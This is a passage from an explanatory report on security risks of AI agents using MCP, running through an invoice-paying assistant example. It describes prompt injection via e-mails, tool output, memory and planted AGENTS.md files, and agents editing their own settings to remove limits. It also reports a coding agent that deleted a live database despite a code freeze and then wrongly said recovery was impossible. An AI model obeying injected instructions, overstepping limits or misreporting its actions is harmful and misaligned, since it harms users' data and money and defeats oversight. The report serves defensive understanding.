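Two days later, Invariant Labs added an experiment without a malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message, and the agent read it as tool output and leaked the user's contacts. This attack was somewhat harder, because the text that had worked in a tool description failed until the researchers adapted it. They suggest that training may give tool outputs less authority than descriptions, and that outputs are less prominent in the context. The researchers ran both experiments on their own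 set-up, so the results show that the attack was possible but not that anyone had lost messages to it.

### Injected text that outlasts the conversation

An injected line normally loses its effect when the conversation ends, because the application starts the next one with a fresh context. But many agents now have a *memory*, a store of notes that the application keeps and adds to later contexts. If the attacker's text gets into that store, it can influence tasks unrelated to the original e-mail.

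*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a mail assistant that starts work whenever a message arrives and then saves a summary, a list of facts, a record of useful steps, or the original text, depending on its design. A summary can be more dangerous than the original because it may leave out signs of where the information came from. In the firm's case, an e-mail in March might leave a note that the supplier has a new account number. When the employee asks the assistant to pay the April invoice, the note enters the context as existing knowledge, even if the employee deleted the e-mail weeks earlier.

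In 2023, Greshake and colleagues warned that an injection could persist by being copied into an assistant's memory. In July 2026, The Next Web reported a test in which researchers e-mailed an inbox they had connected to an agent. The messages passed the normal spam filters, and in more than half of the cases the agent saved the attackers' instructions to long-term memory without telling the user. The user doesn't have to be present for this to happen. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studies e-mails that an agent reads during a routine background check of the inbox.

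Web pages can have the same effect. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (2026) describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent saves hidden text from a page as a fact and relies on it in unrelated tasks weeks later. The delay makes the cause hard to trace because the harmful task's log may contain no suspicious page or message.

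Vendors have fixed some flaws of this kind. OpenAI patched one in ChatGPT on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* (2026). The security company Radware had found that prompt injection through ChatGPT's connections to mail and other services could give an attacker persistent access. Microsoft patched a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let injected text persist through the assistant's memory, according to Kayssel's *MCP Security*, which summarizes a May 2026 report by the researcher Johann Rehberger. Patches like these can block a particular way to write to memory or leak data, but a patch that stopped an assistant from saving anything it reads in an e-mail would make its memory much less useful.

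Some companies have already tried to plant text in assistants' memories for commercial gain. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported links that open an AI assistant with a prefilled instruction to remember a company as a source to recommend. Microsoft saw attempts against several assistants, and the results varied by product and changed as vendors added protections. A biased recommendation does less damage than a stolen payment, but these attempts came from ordinary businesses, not security researchers.

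An agent without a memory feature can still carry injected text forward in files. If the firm's assistant summarises the supplier's e-mail and someone saves the summary in the shared folder, `read_file` will later return it as one of the firm's own documents. Coding agents also read instruction files when they start work, so a change to one can affect every later session. Injected text can also spread between agents. The NSA warns that an agent that takes another agent's output as input may treat hidden instructions in it as commands, even though it never read the original e-mail.

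## How do agents come to act with too much authority?

Injected text can change what an agent tries to do, but the damage depends on what the agent's tools and access tokens allow. If the firm's assistant could only read bank transactions, the altered e-mail from the supplier couldn't make it pay anyone. *Privilege escalation* means gaining the power to do more than was authorised. Whoever altered the e-mail had no right to move the firm's money, but gained the power to do so through the assistant.

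The assistant in this example is a *confused deputy*, a program induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy introduced the term in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler was on a computer shared by many customers. It had permission to write in a system directory to keep usage statistics, and customers could name a file for its debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

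Hardy's remedy was to replace plain file names with *capabilities*, references that carry their own permission. The customer would have had no capability for the billing file to pass to the compiler. Capabilities are harder to apply to an agent. The compiler received the customer's file name separately from its own settings, so a programmer could attach the right permission to each. The assistant receives the employee's request and the attacker's line in the same context, and the model can't reliably identify whose purpose a payment serves.

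### Three different failures

An agent can end up with too much authority in three ways, and each needs a different repair:

| Failure | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has more access than its task needs | The assistant only reports on spending, but its token also permits payments | A narrower token |
| Someone induces the agent to misuse access that it does need | The assistant has to pay invoices, and an altered e-mail redirects one payment | A check on the payment itself |
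| A server gives the agent more access than its user has | The employee may see one department's account, but the server's key opens all of the firm's accounts | A check of each user's permissions on the server |

A server can grant too much access if it relies on its tool list for security. The bank's server may leave `send_payment` off the list for employees with read-only access, but anyone who can reach the server can still send it a `send_payment` call, with or without a model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities*, a training page for security testers, warns that hiding a tool from some users doesn't stop them from calling it. The server has to check the caller's permission again when the call arrives.

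One agent can have several of these failures at once, as Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). GitHub hosts software projects in *repositories*, which can be public or private. The researchers connected an agent to GitHub's official MCP server with a token that covered all of a test user's repositories. In the user's public repository, they posted an issue, a kind of comment that anyone can write, containing injected instructions. When the user asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues, it read the instructions, fetched information from the private repositories, and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move abroad.

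GitHub's server did what the token permitted, and the agent needed to read issues to do its job. If the token had covered only the public repository, the same text could still have misled the agent, but the agent would have had no private data to leak. Claude Desktop, the application in the test, asks users to confirm tool calls by default, though Invariant Labs noted that many people choose to always allow them. GitHub has since added an optional "lockdown mode" to its server. In public repositories, this mode shows the agent only contributions from people with permission to change the code.

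### How an agent gets permission

OAuth is the usual way to give an agent a token. In the simplest case, the bank runs its own MCP server. Suppose instead that an accounting company runs the server and passes payment orders on to the bank. The grant then works like this:

1. The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and names its *authorisation server*, the service that signs users in and issues tokens.
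2. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the employee's browser. The client's request lists the scopes it wants and the MCP server that the token is for.
3. The employee signs in and approves. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a short-lived code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It also has to present a one-time secret that it made at the start, so a thief who has copied only the code can't use it.
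5. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, names this server as its recipient and has the right scope.
6. To reach the bank, the MCP server needs a second token, which the bank issues to it after the employee approves this on the bank's own page.

The employee gives both approvals before the assistant has read any e-mail. The tokens record that the assistant and the accounting company may make payments, but not which payments the employee wants. This matters less with an ordinary program, because its developer has already decided what it will do with the permission. With an agent, the employee approves whatever the model later decides to do within the scope.

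### Where a grant can go wrong

A client may request every scope a server offers so that the employee doesn't have to sign in again. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, quotes Microsoft's advice against granting "full mailbox access where read-only would do". MCP's guidance is to start with few permissions and request more when the server rejects a call for lack of scope. Permissions can still accumulate, so an assistant that needed to make one payment in March may still be able to make payments in April. The client can also request only the scopes that the service has defined. If the bank offers a single scope for payments, a token obtained to pay a €1,200 invoice also permits a payment of €12,000 to anyone.

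Another mistake is *token passthrough*, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to a different service instead of getting its own. If the accounting company's server did this, the bank would receive a request that seemed to come straight from the assistant, and its records wouldn't show the company's part. A dishonest server could also use such a token at the bank for its own purposes. MCP's authorisation rules forbid servers from passing on clients' tokens or accepting tokens meant for another service.

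This rule works only if each token identifies the server it is for. Since June 2025, MCP clients have had to name the intended server when they request a token, so that a malicious server can't collect tokens that work elsewhere. Clients must do this even when the authorisation server doesn't support the feature, but the token they get may then not be tied to any server.

A server can also hold a *shared key*, a single credential that it uses at the bank for all its users. The bank then can't tell the users apart, and each one gets the key's full authority unless the server does its own checks. MCP can set rules for the tokens that clients send, but a client can't see which key the server uses at the bank.

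MCP does have a rule for a related case, which its guidance also calls the confused deputy problem. Suppose the accounting company registers with the bank under one identity and uses it to serve many client programs. Once the employee has approved that identity, the bank may skip its consent page next time. An attacker could then connect their own client program and use the employee's earlier approval. The company's server must therefore ask the employee to consent to each new client program before sending them to the bank's sign-in page.

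An attacker with stolen credentials gets the same authority without having to mislead a model. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, ranks mismanaged tokens and exposed secrets first among ten MCP risks, according to Dhamsania. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, describes an attack on Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server let customers' assistants manage their hosting accounts. An attacker found a flaw in the server, read the session tokens of customers who used it, and compromised 56 customer projects. A session token shows that someone has already signed in, so the attacker didn't need passwords.

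### When a client trusts the wrong sign-in service

An attacker could run one of the authorisation servers that an assistant uses. In a *mix-up attack*, the assistant's client confuses that server with the bank's and sends it the bank's authorisation code, which the attacker can exchange for a token. The July 2026 version of MCP tries to prevent this with *issuer validation*. The authorisation server includes its identifier, called `iss`, in its response, and the client must check that this matches the server it meant to use.

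The same version requires a client to bind the credentials it receives at registration to the authorisation server that issued them, meaning it may use them only with that server. If an MCP server moves to a different authorisation server, the client must register again, according to Model Context Protocol.

A flaw in the official Python library shows why these checks are needed. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that applications built on the library didn't always check a server's answer about where to sign in. A malicious server could make the client send the attacker its credentials, including the one-time secret meant to make a stolen code useless. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, carried out the full exchange in a test and received a working token. An employee who looked carefully at the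 sign-in page wouldn't have noticed anything, because it was genuine.

The maintainers released fixed versions on 7 September, about six weeks after the new specification. In these versions, the client works out which authorisation server it expects before it fetches any details, and refuses a different one. If a program signs in without a person present, its developer also has to state which issuer the credentials belong to, because the library can't determine the issuer itself and there is no user to ask.

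### How MCP's authorisation rules changed

MCP had no rules of this kind at its release and has added some in each version since:

| Version | Main changes to authorisation |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; each developer decides how to control access |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must name the server that a token is for |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for clients to identify themselves, by publishing a document about themselves on the web |
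| July 2026 | Clients must validate the issuer and bind credentials to it; the older method of automatic registration is deprecated |

A new version of the MCP specification doesn't change software that is already running. Dhamsania warns that servers from MCP's first year probably rely on assumptions the specification has since dropped.

Authorisation is still optional in the July version of MCP, but remote servers that use its framework have to follow the OAuth rules. Local servers usually take their credentials from the settings of the computer they run on. Accounts of the July version disagree about what is compulsory, and each is partly right. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reports that it "mandates OAuth 2.1", while Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, writes that the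 protocol requires no authentication by default.

Issuer validation is also partly optional. Clients must check the issuer identifier, but authorisation servers don't have to send it yet, and users of a server that omits it don't get this protection. Model Context Protocol expects a future version to require clients to reject responses that lack the identifier.

### Does the new version leave too much to developers?

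Kale, who builds agent systems for companies, argued in September 2026 that the July version moves security duties from the protocol to the people who implement it. A firm's security software could once focus its checks on the start of a session, but the July version has no sessions, so the server or gateway has to check every request. The server also has to record which user owns each long-running job, instead of relying on the connection that started it.

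Kale's main example is the handle, such as the number the bank's server returns for a draft payment. If the server sends the money for anyone who presents that number, Kale writes, "a handle planted or read via prompt injection is a valid credential". An attacker could use injected text to extract the number from the conversation or replace it with a different draft's number.

Meiri, who manages AI security research at the internet company Akamai, made a similar argument before the release, though he also credited the update with removing major older risks. SC Media, summarising Akamai's report, adds that attackers could put false values in the new `_meta` field to gain privileges. That would work only on a server that accepts what a client sends about itself without checking it.

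However, the session was never a good security boundary. MCP's earlier guidance already told servers not to use sessions for authentication, and PortSwigger lists servers that accept a session ID as proof of identity as vulnerable. A server that followed the old guidance was already checking each request, so it loses little in the change. Kale's point about handles is stronger. A session ID travelled in message headers, which normally stay out of the model's context, while a handle enters that context along with the supplier's e-mail. Checking the caller's identity stops an outsider from using a stolen draft number, but it doesn't stop the assistant from submitting the wrong draft with the employee's own token.

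### Requests from inside the network

A server can also have authority because of where it runs. A firm's internal systems often accept requests from other machines on its network and block all others. If an MCP server on that network fetches any web address it receives, someone outside can use it to reach systems that they couldn't contact directly. This is *server-side request forgery* (SSRF), another case of a confused deputy. The attack can be more serious in cloud data centres, where many machines can get temporary credentials from an internal address that only they can reach.

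SSRF is much older than agents. In an ordinary web application, an attacker usually puts the address the server will contact in a form or a request. With an MCP server, the model supplies that address as an argument, so an attacker may only need to get text into something the model reads.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reported in October that five organisations had repaired this type of flaw after reports from Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher:

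- **Google** fixed its MCP Toolbox for Databases, which helps agents query databases. The toolbox cleaned up the input it received but followed redirects, in which one web address sends the visitor on to another, without checking where they led.
- **JPMorgan Chase** fixed an open-source server for searching documentation. One of its tools checked addresses against a list of permitted sites, but a similar tool fetched any address it received. This server was not part of the bank's payment systems, and Mohiuddin described the flaw as medium severity.
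- **Weaviate**, a database company, restricted a module for Google's services so that it connects only to Google's addresses.
- **DINUM**, the French government's digital directorate, fixed its official MCP server for the country's open-data platform.
- **Tangerang**, a city in Indonesia, fixed a flaw in its own server.

Google's flaw is the best documented of the five. NIST's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, gives Google's own rating of 8.0 out of 10, which counts as high. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin with the discovery and says "a malicious data-driven prompt" could trigger the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed no exploitation of it as of 31 July. For most of the other repairs, the public account comes from Mohiuddin himself.

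JPMorgan's developers adapted their server from an Amazon Web Services (AWS) project that never fetched addresses chosen by the caller, and introduced the flaw when they extended it. AWS disclosed a similar flaw of its own in *CVE-2026-15643* (2026). Its MCP server for HealthLake, a store of medical records, could send temporary credentials to an outside address. The server split long results into pages and didn't check that the link to the next page led back to HealthLake. The flaw affected versions before 0.0.14.

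A list of forbidden addresses isn't enough to prevent SSRF, because a domain name can point to a harmless machine when the server checks it and to an internal one a moment later, when the server connects. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the internet's main standards body, therefore calls for servers to check the IP address at the moment of connection and again after every redirect. It also recommends that the operating system limit which machines the server can contact, in case the server's own check fails.

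Mohiuddin sees the five cases as evidence of a structural problem. In May he had predicted that teams with no code in common would all make the same mistake, and by October they had. But SSRF also recurs in ordinary web applications developed independently, so the same result would probably have occurred even if MCP servers were no worse than other software. Mohiuddin was looking specifically for this flaw, and we can't judge how common it is from five repairs without knowing how many servers he examined.

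The draft's statement that MCP has no binding security requirements is too strong, given the rules on tokens and issuers. NIST's entry on a flaw in a security module for Spring AI, a kit for building AI applications, refers to "mandatory SSRF mitigations" in MCP's security specifications. The module did not apply them to the addresses that a program looks up during sign-in until version 0.1.9 fixed the flaw. A tool that fetches documents for a user is a different part of the software, and its developer may never read the rules for sign-in.

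### When agents trust other agents

Some firms divide work among several agents. Suppose the assistant reads mail but can't make payments, and asks a separate finance agent to pay invoices. The supplier's altered e-mail may still lead the assistant to request a payment to the attacker's account. If the finance agent treats the assistant's requests as if they came from the employee, separating the two agents gives little protection.

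Mohiuddin calls a broader version of this *protocol pivoting*. In the draft's example, an injected instruction leads an agent to use an MCP tool on an internal system. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent through the Agent2Agent protocol. The second agent inherits the trust placed in the first and negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The attack can succeed even if each protocol works as designed, because none of them covers the whole chain.

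*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), the May paper in which Mohiuddin proposed the name, calls the technique "a new attack class". The June draft uses the milder word "pattern" and acknowledges earlier work on similar movement between tools within MCP. Others in the security industry stress how little is new. Bishop Fox calls SSRF and token passthrough "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging", and PortSwigger says an MCP server can have the same vulnerabilities as any other web service. Neither is replying to Mohiuddin, and both are writing about individual servers, so their comments don't settle whether a chain of agents deserves its own category.

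"New class" seems an overstatement, because the finance agent is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, and attackers have long moved from one trusted machine to the next inside company networks. But the old problem is harder to fix in this setting. Hardy's compiler received a file name, which a system could check against the customer's permissions. The finance agent receives a request that another model has written in ordinary language, possibly after summarising several e-mails, and the request may no longer show that the account number came from an outsider.

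*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on a system of six agents. Four of the six could be led to exceed their permitted scope in at least one way, even with instructions to stay within their roles. Giving each role only the tools it needed eliminated privilege escalation in the test. Signing the messages between agents and recording where their content came from cut injection from one agent to another by 91%. In a case like the firm's, the record of origin probably matters more than the signature, because an assistant that acted on the supplier's e-mail would sign the fraudulent request too.

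## What are the risks when an agent can run system commands?

`run_command` is the broadest of the assistant's five tools. It passes a line of text to the operating system, which runs it with the permissions of the employee's account. The assistant can therefore start any program, and through it open any file, that the employee could. Some of those files hold credentials, such as the browser's saved log-ins, the keys developers use to reach their servers, and access tokens stored by other applications.

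Here are the arguments of a `read_file` call and of a `run_command` call:

```json
{"path": "invoices/4417.pdf"}
{"command": "python3 monthly_report.py"}
```

The developer of a `read_file` tool can make it reject every path outside a shared folder, and the tool can't change what it reads. A call that runs a system command to start a script is harder to judge. An input schema can confirm only that the command is text, while the command's effect depends on what the script contains, which may have changed since anyone last looked.

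A command tool also weakens the limits on other tools. Suppose the firm removes `send_payment` because it wants a person to make every payment. If the bank's access token is in a file on the employee's computer, the assistant can still run a command that uses the token to send the bank a payment order. A reviewer who read only the list of tools would wrongly conclude that the assistant couldn't pay anyone.

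The employee's account normally lacks administrator rights, so most commands can't alter the operating system. That limit does little to protect the firm, because an ordinary account can reach its documents, customer records and log-ins. Developers accept the risk because one command tool can replace hundreds of narrow ones. A coding agent, for example, has to install libraries, run tests and search thousands of files.

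Harm can start with a flaw in ordinary software, injected text, or an unprovoked mistake. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, lists failures to check input and failures to distinguish input from instructions as separate categories. A programmer can usually patch the first kind.

### When input reaches a shell unchecked

A *shell* is a program that interprets typed commands. It gives some characters a special meaning. A semicolon, for example, separates one command from the next. Suppose a developer writes a tool that counts the lines in a file by pasting the file's name into a shell command. If the name contains a semicolon followed by a second command, the shell runs both commands.

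The remedy resembles the parameterised query for databases. The tool gives the operating system the program's name and each argument as separate items, and no shell interprets them:

```python
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", filename])
```

The line-counting program `wc` now receives the whole file name, including the semicolon, as one value. Some programs still need extra care, because certain arguments make them run other programs.

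The NSA describes open-source MCP agents that skipped such checks, which let attackers run any command through a simple tool. It also reports a flaw (CVE-2025-49596) in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers during development. The Inspector has to start a local server to test it, so a request to the Inspector can name a command to run. Before version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, the Inspector didn't verify these requests, so an attacker could use crafted messages to run commands on the developer's computer.

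This attack didn't depend on misleading a model. Even a model that ignored every injected instruction would have left the Inspector just as exposed.

### When injected text reaches a coding agent

In 2025, the code editor Cursor had a flaw that attackers could exploit by misleading its model. Cursor's agent needed the user's approval to edit an existing file that lists the local MCP servers Cursor should start, but it could create new files, including this one, without asking. Injected text, for instance in a chat message that the agent read, could lead it to create the file with an attacker's command inside, which Cursor would then run.

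The flaw, CVE-2025-54135, is also called CurXecute, and Cursor's developers fixed it in the 1.3 series. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) discusses it with a related flaw, MCPoison. In MCPoison, once a user had approved a server's settings, later malicious versions of them needed no new approval. In both cases, an attacker who controlled a settings file could control which commands ran.

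Attackers can also use the instruction files that coding agents load when they start. In many projects this file is named `AGENTS.md` and contains the developers' coding conventions and other guidance. NVIDIA's security testers point out that agents trust these files by design, so a malicious software library could influence an agent by creating or changing one while the project is being built. According to Google Cloud, an instruction file can affect which tools an agent uses and which files it trusts without containing any exploit code. So a scanner that looks for malicious code could miss it.

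Instruction files can also turn up outside any project. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes an `AGENTS.md` in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes. An agent working in that folder followed it and tried to install a package known to be malicious, but Forever's software stopped the installation before any code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there. A website may have saved it, since websites can save files to the Downloads folder without a click from the user.

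Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but an instruction file is plain text and doesn't trigger that check. The malicious file in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) targeted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Markovic explains that Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` file only in trusted folders, and that Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

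In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the real package was run once, in an isolated virtual machine. The researchers wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code, which followed it about 50% of the time and exposed the user's login token. They found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the files and attacks were different.

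KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Forever sells monitoring for agents. Forever's estimate of how many firms are exposed is unclear. According to one passage, about half of customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. According to another, about half of companies have employees who run such agents at all, which would be much less alarming.

A planted instruction file can influence several products if they read the same format. KIberblick reports that Codex, Cursor and others read `AGENTS.md`, and that since September Claude Code has also read it when a folder has no `CLAUDE.md`, Anthropic's own format. Starting agents only in a dedicated project folder makes an unexpected instruction file easier to notice.

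### Mistakes without an attacker

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had imposed a *code freeze*, telling the agent to change nothing, but he reported that it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

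Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the agent's context. Nothing outside the model enforced it, and the agent still had permission to delete database records. Replit's change is a better safeguard because an agent with access only to a development database can't delete the live one, even if it misreads its instructions.

This kind of harm is still a problem. Adversa AI's *Top AI Coding Agent security resources* (2026) lists several newly found flaws from July 2026, but reports that the month's most discussed failure, a loss that a user reported, "needed no attacker at all."

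A small mistake in a system command can do serious damage. One line can delete a whole folder, usually without moving anything to a recycle bin, and an agent may run it in the wrong folder or misunderstand which files the user still needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) proposes putting more of the protection in the file system, the part of the operating system that stores files. Its system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area where the user can review them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, YoloFS enabled agents to correct their own mistakes, and the user could still review all the changes in all 11. On 112 routine tasks, it required fewer interactions with the user and matched the usual success rate.

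A staging area works for files because the computer can discard a change before it takes effect. It wouldn't have saved Lemkin's database if the database was on another machine, and it can't undo an e-mail or a payment that has been sent.

### Local MCP servers run with the user's rights

An agent's computer can also run a harmful command before the model has made a single tool call. To use a local MCP server, an application needs a settings entry such as this one:

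```json
{
  "command": "python3",
  "args": ["invoice_server.py"]
}
```

The application starts the named program, the MCP server, which normally runs under the same user account as the application. The server is an ordinary program, so it can act without waiting for an MCP message. A server whose only tool returns the weather could read the employee's documents as soon as it starts, and an approval prompt for the weather tool wouldn't prevent that.

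Installing a local server therefore requires as much trust as installing any other program. According to Model Context Protocol's security policy, a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". The policy adds that the local connection "is not a sandbox", so anyone who wants a server to have fewer rights than the application must enforce that limit separately. The maintainers still accept reports of flaws that an attacker can reach through a remote connection or use to escape a sandbox.

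This design led to the flaws that OX Security reported in April 2026. The official MCP libraries run whatever command they receive, and OX found products in which an outsider could supply that command, for example through a web page or injected text that changed a settings file. One was LiteLLM, which connects applications to models from many companies. A signed-in user could provide settings for a local server, and LiteLLM would run the command in them. Its developers have fixed the flaw.

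OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* cites more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These numbers show how widely developers use the software, not how many systems an attacker could break into, because many products built on the libraries never let an outsider influence the command. OX's tests are stronger evidence. Its researchers ran commands on six live services and placed a trial malicious server in nine of the eleven public directories they tried.

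According to OX, Anthropic declined to change the design because it considered the libraries' way of starting servers a secure default, and left input checks to developers. Cantina, a security company, says a product becomes unsafe when a model, a user's input or an editable settings file can influence the command that starts a server. Vaughan (2026), in *The MCP STDIO Remote Code Execution Flaw*, likewise argues that teams should examine how their own application configures and starts servers.

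OX proposed that the libraries start only servers declared in a manifest, or only commands on an approved list. An approved list would stop the crudest attacks, but in one product OX's researchers got past such a list by changing the arguments of a permitted command. A manifest would be stricter, as long as neither an attacker nor a misled agent could edit it.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) requires clients that offer one-click installation of local servers to show the user the exact command before running it. It also advises clients to run the server in a sandbox.

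### How a sandbox works

The limits of a sandbox apply whatever the model has decided to do. Suppose the assistant writes a script that adds up the month's invoices and runs it in a sandbox:

1. The application asks the operating system to apply the limits before the script's first line runs. Any program that the script starts inherits them.
2. File limits let the script read the invoice folder and write to one output folder. If it tries to open the browser's saved log-ins, the operating system refuses.
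3. Network limits block the script's connections. If a script does need the network, the sandbox can send its traffic through a *proxy*, a program that forwards requests only to approved addresses.
4. A system-call filter limits what the script can ask of the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls for tasks such as opening a file or starting another program. A script that adds up invoices has no reason to load a device driver or inspect another program's memory, so the filter can block those calls.

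The NSA recommends several existing systems for restricting what programs can do. On Linux, seccomp filters system calls, but it can't filter them by which file a program is trying to open. AppArmor and SELinux add rules about which files and other resources each program may use. On Windows, AppContainer starts a program with very little access, and the developer grants it specific permissions. The agency also advises firms to deny MCP servers access to files and internal networks they don't need, and to filter outgoing traffic.

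A *container* combines several of these limits. It gives a program its own files, network connection and list of running processes. But all containers on a computer share one kernel, so a flaw in it can let a program escape. A *virtual machine* has a separate kernel that runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who took over that kernel would still have to break through the software that simulates the hardware. Virtual machines usually need more memory and take longer to start, so developers often prefer containers for short tasks.

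How much either enclosure restricts a command depends on its settings. If the employee gives a container access to their whole home folder, a command run inside it can read the same credentials as a command run outside it.

### Why a sandbox needs both file and network limits

If only file access is limited, a misled agent could still send out anything it is allowed to read. The firm's assistant has to read invoices to do its work, so file limits can't block access to them, but network limits can stop a command from sending them to an attacker.

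Network limits alone can also be bypassed. A command with no network access could change a start-up script or settings file that a program outside the sandbox later reads. That program has full network access, so it could carry out the attacker's instruction the next time the employee opens it.

The agent's own settings need particular protection, because if an agent can edit the file that defines its limits, injected text can make it remove those limits. In the Cursor flaw and in Forever's test of Codex, the agent changed its settings before the attacker's program ran. Adversa AI reports a third case, in which a coding agent rewrote its list of MCP servers after reading hidden text on a web page.

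The operating system should enforce limits on file access, because checks inside the application are easier to bypass. For example, a *symbolic link* is a folder entry that points to a file somewhere else. An application that checks only the link's name may treat an edit as inside the project when it changes a file outside it. Adversa AI describes a pattern of flaws across leading coding assistants involving such links and approval prompts.

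### What coding agents allow by default

Vendors set different default limits on what commands can do, and they change them often. In early 2026, OpenAI's documentation for Codex described a sandbox that was on by default. Commands could normally write only inside the current project and had no network access, and Codex asked the user for permission before exceeding those limits.

Claude Code relied more on the user's permission at that time. It could read files in the project but asked before editing them or running most commands. Anthropic had added a sandbox in October 2025, but users had to switch it on. Sandboxed commands could write to the working folder and reach approved internet domains through a proxy. They could also read most of the disk unless the user blocked specific folders, so protecting credentials depended heavily on the network limit.

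In October 2025, Cursor 2.0 began sandboxing commands by default on Macs. Commands not on the user's approved list could read and write files in the project but couldn't reach the internet.

A firm can't tell which limits apply from a product's name alone. *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security* (Plaskett, 2026), a white paper from the security company NCC Group, covers the permission models of Claude Code's command-line and desktop versions separately. Users can also loosen the settings, and a sandbox for commands may not cover an agent's other tools. For example, Claude Code's sandbox applied to commands and the programs they started, but its built-in tools for reading and editing files followed separate permission rules.

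### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox doesn't prevent an agent from taking a permitted action that the user didn't want. If a coding agent may write to a project, it can delete the project's files or add a flaw to the code, and the damage may spread when a developer later runs that code outside the sandbox. Files can also be stolen through an approved internet address. Coding agents often need access to a site such as GitHub to download libraries, and an attacker may be able to receive stolen files through an account on the same site.

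Narrower permissions reduce these risks, but they also limit what the agent can do. The firm could give a command read-only access to the invoices and no network access, which is enough to add them up. A coding agent under the same limits couldn't save its changes or download a missing library. Lemkin's agent needed a database to build his application, and a sandbox that allowed a connection to the live database would not have prevented the deletion.

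Sandboxing commands also doesn't restrict tools on remote servers, because their actions happen on someone else's computer. The firm could run every command in a virtual machine without a network connection and still lose €1,200 through `send_payment`, because the application sends that call straight to the bank's server without going through the sandbox.

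## What are the risks when an agent can reach a bank account?

The firm's assistant pays invoices through the bank's own MCP server, but other agents have different kinds of access. Some log in with the customer's password, some can only read the account, and a few hold money of their own. The harm from a mistake or an attack depends heavily on which kind the customer has chosen.

### Six routes to the money

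| Route | What the agent can do | Who can cut it off | Can anyone reverse a payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own login | Almost anything the customer can do online | The customer, by changing the password, or the bank, by blocking the agent | Sometimes, depending on the type of payment |
| Read-only open banking | See balances and transactions | The customer or the bank | It makes no payments, but nobody can recall leaked data |
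| Payment-initiation interface | Submit a transfer for the customer to approve | The customer, by refusing approval or withdrawing consent | Rarely, once the bank has accepted the order |
| Payment company's MCP server | Whatever its tools and the token permit | The account holder, by revoking the token, or the company | It depends on the payment method |
| Account or card issued for an agent | Spend up to the balance or limit | The business that owns it, or the issuer | The holder can dispute card purchases, but transfers are harder to recover |
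| Crypto wallet | Transfer whatever the wallet holds | Whoever controls the key, by moving the funds elsewhere | Usually only the recipient, by sending the money back |

The customer's login gives an agent the broadest access to a bank account. The agent uses the bank's website as the customer would, and a password can't restrict the agent to one payee. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, most banks require people to log in themselves, so an agent that logs in for a customer breaks the bank's rules even with the customer's permission.

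*Open banking* lets customers share account data with another company without giving it their password. Budgeting programs such as Quicken already use it. In the EU and Britain, a licensed company can also send the bank a transfer order through a payment-initiation interface, and the customer normally approves the order with the bank.

Payment companies such as Stripe and PayPal launched MCP servers in 2025. Businesses use them mainly to manage incoming payments, but an agent that can issue refunds can also send money out. A firm that checks only for a tool called `send_payment` could miss the refund tool.

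Giving the agent a separate account limits the loss to that account's balance, provided the agent can't top it up from the firm's main account. A crypto wallet can limit losses in the same way, but the owner has little recourse after a mistake. Anyone with the wallet's private key, a secret number, can sign a transfer, and no bank reviews it. The issuers of some digital currencies can freeze funds, but that doesn't return them to the owner.

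### How a €1,200 payment can go wrong

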